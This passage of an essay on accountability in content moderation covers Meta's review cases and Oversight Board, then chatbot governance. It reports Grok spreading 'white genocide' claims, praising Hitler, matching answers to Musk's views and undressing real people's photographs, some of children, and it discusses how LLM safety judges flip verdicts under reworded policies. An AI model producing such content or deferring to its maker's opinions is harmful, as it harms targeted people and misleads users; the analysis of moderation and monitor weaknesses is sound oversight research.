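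The father lost years of email and photographs along with the account. Griffin and Stallman want users who completely lose access in this way to have a real exchange with a human representative. An exchange would have been particularly useful here because the father could have produced the medical messages and, later, the police finding.

### Two reviewers who disagreed

In May 2023 a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video of a politician speaking in parliament. He compared the country's crisis with a myth about human sacrifice in ancient Egypt and recalled having said that public officials, including himself, should be "hanged". Meta's software flagged the video 45 times between June and September, according to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). Human reviewers examined only two of these reports. One reviewer found no violation,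 and another later decided that the video broke the rule against violence and incitement.

Meta left the video up while its policy and subject specialists reviewed it. They decided that it broke no rule after considering the whole speech and the outlet's caption, independence from the politician and record of not posting incitement. Meta said that reviewers in the ordinary queue find it hard to tell a credible threat from heated rhetoric. The company then referred the case to the Board, which consulted experts on Pakistani language and politics and agreed with the specialists.

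In *Platforms on the hook?*, Vargas Penagos (2025) opens with this case and argues that the way platforms combine people and software matters for human rights. The details support him. The video reached the specialists because the outlet belonged to cross-check, a programme in which Meta gives selected accounts additional review, and not because the two reviewers disagreed. If an ordinary user had posted the same video, Meta would probably have removed it after the adverse decision.

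A platform could instead escalate a post when two reviewers disagree about it, since disagreement is a good sign that the post needs someone with more time and context. It could also limit repeated flags on a post that a reviewer has cleared, unless the rule has changed or new information has come in. In this case, the video went through another review even though one reviewer had already made the correct decision.

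Extra review also depends on having people to do it. Meta wrongly removed an Indian Urdu-language newspaper's post reporting on the Taliban. It had a separate review queue for removals that might be serious mistakes, but the post did not get that review. According to the Oversight Board, Meta attributed this to the number of Urdu-speaking reviewers and the low priority its software gave the post. The Board recommended more capacity for this queue in every language.

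Specialists can also be slow. Meta took 18 months to reach a final decision on a documentary about child abuse in Pakistan, by which time people had viewed it 21.8 million times, according to the Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024). The Board questioned whether Meta had enough resources to review videos in Urdu.

### How the reviewers' circumstances differed

The table applies the seven conditions to the people who reviewed material in four of the cases. It omits the breast cancer case because it is not known whether anyone reviewed the post before the Board took it up.

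| Condition | Cartoon: the 210 successful appeals | Holocaust denial: review in May 2023 | Google photographs: first human review | Pakistani speech: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Apparently enough | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently enough |
| Competence | Yes, for this image | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Information | Yes | Probably, since the claims were in the post | No, the medical context was missing | Yes |
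| Independent judgement | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Authority | Yes, over one copy | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Incentive to disagree | Unknown | Unknown | Probably weak | Unknown |
| Route to the upstream policy | An alert that led to no action | None known | None known | Not tested, as the rule allowed the post |

Several entries are inferences from the results. Reviewers who kept restoring the cartoon evidently had the knowledge and time to judge it, but they might have struggled with a harder picture. Most of the missing information is about working conditions.

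### The Oversight Board as a reviewer of rules

The Board also reviews the policies behind the decisions. Its *2024 Annual Report* (Oversight Board, 2026) states that the Board has made more than 300 recommendations to Meta since January 2021, with "implementation or progress" on 74 per cent of them. The Board requires proof from Meta before it counts a recommendation as implemented. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company has responded to 326 recommendations.

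The 74 per cent figure includes both finished and unfinished work, and it counts a new sentence in a policy the same as a new system for correcting matching banks. Some of the changes are clearly useful. When the Pakistani outlet posted its video, Meta's exception for posts that raise awareness of a threat appeared only in its instructions to reviewers. Meta added the exception to its public rules in December 2023, as the Board had earlier recommended, so users can now cite it in an appeal.

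Other changes have taken years. In the breast cancer case in January 2021, the Board asked Meta to clarify how Instagram's guidelines relate to Facebook's rules. Meta updated the wording on nudity soon afterwards, but it still had not finished aligning the two sets of rules when the Board decided the Holocaust denial case three years later. Meta said it had prioritized work on regulatory compliance.

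These recommendations mostly concerned flaws that Meta was willing to discuss. Meta's changes in January 2025 tested what the Board could do when the company had already decided to rewrite major policies.

### Meta's rule changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta raised the level of confidence its software needs before removing a post, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and relaxed its rules on contentious subjects such as immigration and gender identity. It also stopped looking proactively for less serious violations, so some abusive posts might stay up unless a user reported them, as BOOM explained in *Meta Made Sweeping Moderation Changes ‘hastily’, Says Oversight Board*.

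Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the reasons for the policy in a public video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025). He said that it was time to return to the company's roots in free expression, that governments and traditional media had pushed for more and more censorship, and that Meta's systems made too many mistakes. An identifiable person had therefore justified an upstream policy in public, which rarely happens when a platform changes a threshold.

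But the people he addressed had no power to delay or reject the changes. Fox News published the story as an exclusive (Singman, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program as Zuckerberg vows to restore free expression*). In the New York Times, Isaac and Schleifer (2025, *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*) interpreted the announcement as a sign that Meta was repositioning itself for the new presidency. The Board said it would work with Meta "in the coming weeks" to understand the changes in greater detail (quoted in Fortune, 2025), which suggests it had not fully examined them in advance.

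If software removes many permitted posts, Zuckerberg's complaint about mistakes is a sensible reason to require more confidence before it acts. EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused errors, and pointed to reports that some of these errors had suppressed LGBTQ+ content. But the complaint doesn't justify permitting speech that the rules used to prohibit, because a removal that correctly applies a rule is not an enforcement mistake. Changing the rules has to be justified by the value of the newly permitted speech, weighed against the harm it may do to the people it targets.

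The Board initially welcomed Meta's renewed emphasis on free speech. A Tech Policy Press commentary, *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights*, called this an "ill-considered quasi-endorsement" and argued that the Board should first have analysed the changes under human rights law. Board member Paolo Carozza later told Engadget (*The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*) that the Board would examine Meta's new hate speech rules through four cases it already had open.

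In April 2025, the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing its policy changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta had also released no information about whether it had first assessed their effects on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations and urged Meta to examine possible adverse effects, which Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* described as a sharp rebuke.

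The Board rebuked Meta more than three months after the company announced the new rules, which had not affected the outcome of any case the Board decided that day. Its binding rulings therefore applied only to the individual posts, and its objections to the new policies were advice. In Bovens's terms, the Board could question and judge Meta's conduct but could not impose consequences for the rule changes. An earlier review would have given the Board a chance to influence the policies before they applied to users, although Meta could still have rejected its advice.

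## Cases in which the rules are built into an AI system that generates content

Meta announced its new rules, so users and the Oversight Board could read them and object. But a chatbot's developer can change the answers millions of people receive by editing a few lines of text that most users never see.

### What a person can justify

At the generation stage, people choose the rules and settings that shape the system's answers, and sometimes decide what to do about a conversation afterwards. The table lists the decisions that someone could give reasons for.

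| Decision | What a person could justify | What the reasons leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour rules | Why the system should refuse or allow a kind of request | Whether the system follows the rules |
| Training targets | Why some example answers count as good and others as bad | What else the model learns from the examples |
| System prompt | Why each standing instruction is there | How the model combines it with other instructions |
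| Output filter | What it blocks, and at what score | Which harmless outputs it also blocks |
| Response to a flagged conversation | Why staff banned or reported this account | Whether the criteria they applied were right |

Only the last of these is a decision about a particular user. The others are upstream policies.

The system prompt attracts the most attention because it is in ordinary language and easy to change. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), policymakers have begun to treat such instructions as a way to control AI systems. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, doubt that prompts are reliable enough for this. They point out that a model receives instructions in layers. The developer's instructions take priority over those of a company that builds on the model, and the company's take priority over the user's.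 A company that thinks it is writing a firm rule may only be adding one instruction to several others, some of which conflict with it.

### Why nobody can check each answer first

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, refers to hundreds of millions of users in a letter to the Canadian government. If 200 million people each sent one message a day and a reviewer spent 18 seconds on each reply, the pace of the Snapchat moderators in the experiment on explanations, the work would take a million hours a day, or 125,000 eight-hour shifts. Users would also have to wait for answers that now take seconds, and strangers would read all their private conversations.

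People can still approve the instructions before release, test the system on sample requests, check a sample of its outputs and examine conversations that software flags. In the cases below, companies skipped some of these steps or carried them out badly.

### Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for these replies, according to an xAI statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else.

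xAI did have an approval process. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its code review for prompt changes "was circumvented". In a code review, a colleague checks a change before it goes live. At least one person could evidently change the live prompt without that check, so the approval depended on employees choosing to follow the procedure.

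The company reversed the change and promised new measures to stop employees from altering the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on each change, according to IT-Online. It did not disclose who had made the change or how (*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*), or what had happened to the staff involved (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

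This was the second such incident in about three months. In February, xAI had also blamed biased answers on an unauthorised prompt change, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Both explanations may be true, but outsiders cannot test them, and nobody has had to explain in public why they made either change.

The July failure had a different cause. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Late on 7 July, xAI also updated other code that affects how Grok works on X. This update accidentally added a set of obsolete instructions, according to an xAI statement reproduced in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes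 for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*.

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed the obsolete code, which it said had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). It is unclear how much the new line about political incorrectness contributed.

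Publishing the prompt let journalists find that line and report it, but the published text did not show old instructions that entered through other code. The safeguards promised in May were meant to stop employees from changing the prompt without permission, whereas the July change was, by xAI's account, an ordinary software update. To catch it, an approver would have had to see every instruction the model would receive and test how the model behaved with them.

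A week later xAI reported two more faults, recorded on the programmer Willison's blog (2025). When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and matched its answer to that. xAI attributed the second fault to the model's reasoning about who had made it. If that is right, nobody had written an instruction to consult Musk, so a reviewer who read only the prompt would have found nothing to object to. xAI changed the prompts and published the new versions.

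### The sexualised images of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and have it undress them. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images. Of those images, 81 per cent showed people who appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. Bryant reports in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* that at one point users were creating more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour, some of which showed children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

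At the Snapchat moderators' pace, 30 people working without a break could have looked at 6,000 images an hour. But they would have needed software to pick those images out of everything Grok produced, and xAI could have used the same software to block them. The important decision was whether to let Grok make such pictures of real people at all.

Canada's privacy commissioner examined that decision most directly. In January, he initiated complaints against X Corp. and xAI. He investigated whether the companies had valid consent to use people's personal information in this way and whether a reasonable person would accept its use for such a service, according to his office. To satisfy the second test, a company must justify the product's purpose, regardless of what any single user does with it.

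In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) announced that the companies had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy harms. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne said the protections should have been there "at the outset" (BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*). He recommended suspending the tool until they were in place (Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). xAI accepted only some of his recommendations.

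The British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Mann (2026) reported in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that the duties Ofcom listed included updating a risk assessment before making any significant change to a service. This comes close to requiring a justification before release. But by 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding. It had also found a fault, not directly related to the reports about Grok, that let some accounts see pornography without proving their age, and X fixed this immediately.

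Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual EU reports on its systemic risks assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X's service, or at least a related system. The European Commission is investigating. If X had assessed Grok, it would have had to write down why it considered the risks of Grok's image tool acceptable, and regulators could have questioned those reasons.

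Neither Vergnolle's article nor Ofcom's case page names anyone who approved the permissive setting or gave reasons for it, and the Canadian findings are against the companies rather than individuals. Vergnolle believes that xAI removed the safeguards or never built them, in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could have reviewed a decision to launch the tool, but could not have monitored how an estimated 83.5 million monthly users were using Grok.

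### A flagged conversation at OpenAI

People read some chatbot conversations after software flags them. If a user seems to be planning to harm others, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team can ban accounts, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. According to O'Leary's letter, the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

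OpenAI's criteria for a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. According to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities. O'Leary's letter does not name these leaders.

The reviewers seem to have had the time to discuss the case and the authority to ban the account. According to OpenAI, they lacked evidence of planning that met the threshold. The threshold was an upstream policy, which the company has since changed. According to O'Leary, mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts helped to refine the criteria, which now allow for users who pose a risk of imminent violence but do not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. She wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June account today, it would refer it to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* repeats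 the more flexible criteria.

The old threshold may still have been reasonable when OpenAI set it. Suppose software flags 10,000 accounts and five of the users are planning an attack. With strict criteria, the police might receive 20 reports, including one about a user who is planning an attack. With looser criteria, they might receive 500 reports, including three about such users, but the other 497 would be about people who were planning nothing. Someone has to decide how many such mistaken reports are acceptable, and should record the reasons in advance, because the answer will look obvious after an attack.

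O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the work with experts had begun several months earlier, before the shooting. She did not say in the letter whether OpenAI staff had applied the new criteria to accounts they had already banned. If the criteria were in place before the shooting, reviewing those accounts again might have led to a referral in time.

After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed. The company promised to improve that system, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect potential violence. A named executive explained the company's conduct to ministers who could propose laws in response, which is much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than anything xAI did after its prompt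 changes. But that explanation came only after a mass shooting, and the public still has only OpenAI's description of what the reviewers saw.

### When the policy is the prompt

Some platforms moderate posts by giving a language model their written policy, a method known as policy-as-prompt. Their moderation also depends on the wording of a prompt. They no longer have to train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples, and they can change enforcement from the next post by editing the prompt.

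Putting the policy in a prompt is faster, but it loses some protection against misreadings. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify, points out that under the older method, annotators tested draft guidelines on difficult examples, and their individual mistakes tended to average out across a large set of labels. A prompt has to convey the whole policy by itself.

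Palla and colleagues tested how much the form of a prompt matters. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to classify 2,115 descriptions from users' playlist requests, which moderators had already labelled. A prompt divided into sections and bullet points gave the most accurate results, and a wordy one gave the least accurate. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, were each right about 79 per cent of the time but led the model to classify some requests differently. Comparing only their accuracy would not reveal that switching between them changes some decisions.

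Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, separated changes in wording from changes in meaning. They asked language models to judge whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, had acted safely under a written policy. They then reworded the policy, for example by using synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front, and had three annotators confirm that the meaning was the same. Since a model may give different verdicts even on identical prompts, they subtracted that background rate:

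excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change when the prompt is repeated

The excess flip rate reached 9.1 per cent among the four small models Weng and colleagues tested. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four. When the researchers deliberately made the policy more lenient, 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts changed, almost all in the expected direction. They conclude that the models react about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to real changes in policy. Their headline figures suggest a clear difference between the two, though 9.1 per cent is still a large effect for an edit that should have none.

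A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess flips, so better models may largely solve this problem. The test also included far more ambiguous cases than the original dataset and did not involve posts on a platform. But on a platform that makes a million decisions a day, an excess of even 1 per cent would change 10,000 outcomes daily after an edit that nobody considered a policy change.

Hu found that small models vary greatly in how sensitive they are to changes in the prompt. On one benchmark, rewording the instruction cut the false-alarm rate from 97 to 49 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, while the rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B changed by three points or less. On another, Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", and the share of items that Gemma should have flagged but missed rose from 6 to 46 per cent.

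These results add to Keydar and colleagues' doubts about whether a reason for the written rule also explains the model's decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that depends less on wording. It compares each post with stored precedents, and staff change the policy by relabelling those precedents, without changing the underlying models. Reviewers could then argue about concrete examples, though someone would still have to choose them well.

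### Approval, testing and logs

The justification for a change to a prompt is checkable if someone other than the author can find out who approved the change, what they expected it to do and what it did. xAI's experience in May 2025 suggests that the software should block a change from being deployed until a second person has approved it. The approver should see the complete set of instructions, including any that other code adds.

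Staff can review every test answer that an edit changes, even though they cannot read every answer a chatbot gives. Before release, they can run the old and new versions on the same test requests and compare the results. Suppose the outcome changes on 300 of 10,000 requests, while running the old version a second time changes 100. The edit then has an excess flip rate of about 2 per cent. Reviewers cannot tell which of the 300 changes are due to chance, but at five minutes each they could examine all of them in 25 hours.

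The test can reveal only the faults that its requests trigger. A few ordinary questions would probably have exposed the May fault, because Grok was bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations. To catch the July fault, testers would have needed conversations that contained extremist posts. Before testing the image tool, someone would have had to decide that undressing a real person in an image counted as a failure. Otherwise a test could have recorded Grok's compliance as a success.

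Palla and colleagues recommend a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. They worry that documenting every small edit would be too much work, but that leaving some out would make changes in enforcement hard to trace. A platform could avoid much of this difficulty by saving every version automatically and requiring a written reason whenever an edit changes the test results. Staff would then not have to guess in advance which edits are minor.

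The log should also record the model version and filter settings, because replacing the model can change the results even if the prompt stays the same. Weng and colleagues propose a similar record for models used to judge safety, including the model version, the number of repeated runs and the date of the audit. If each output is labeled with its prompt and model versions, investigators can trace a bad answer to the change that preceded it, though they may still struggle to tell whether the problem was the prompt's wording or how the model interpreted it.

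Reviews of flagged conversations need a log too, with strict limits on who can read it. The log should record what the reviewers saw, which criteria they applied and who made the final decision. When the criteria change, staff can use the log to find earlier cases that would now have a different outcome.
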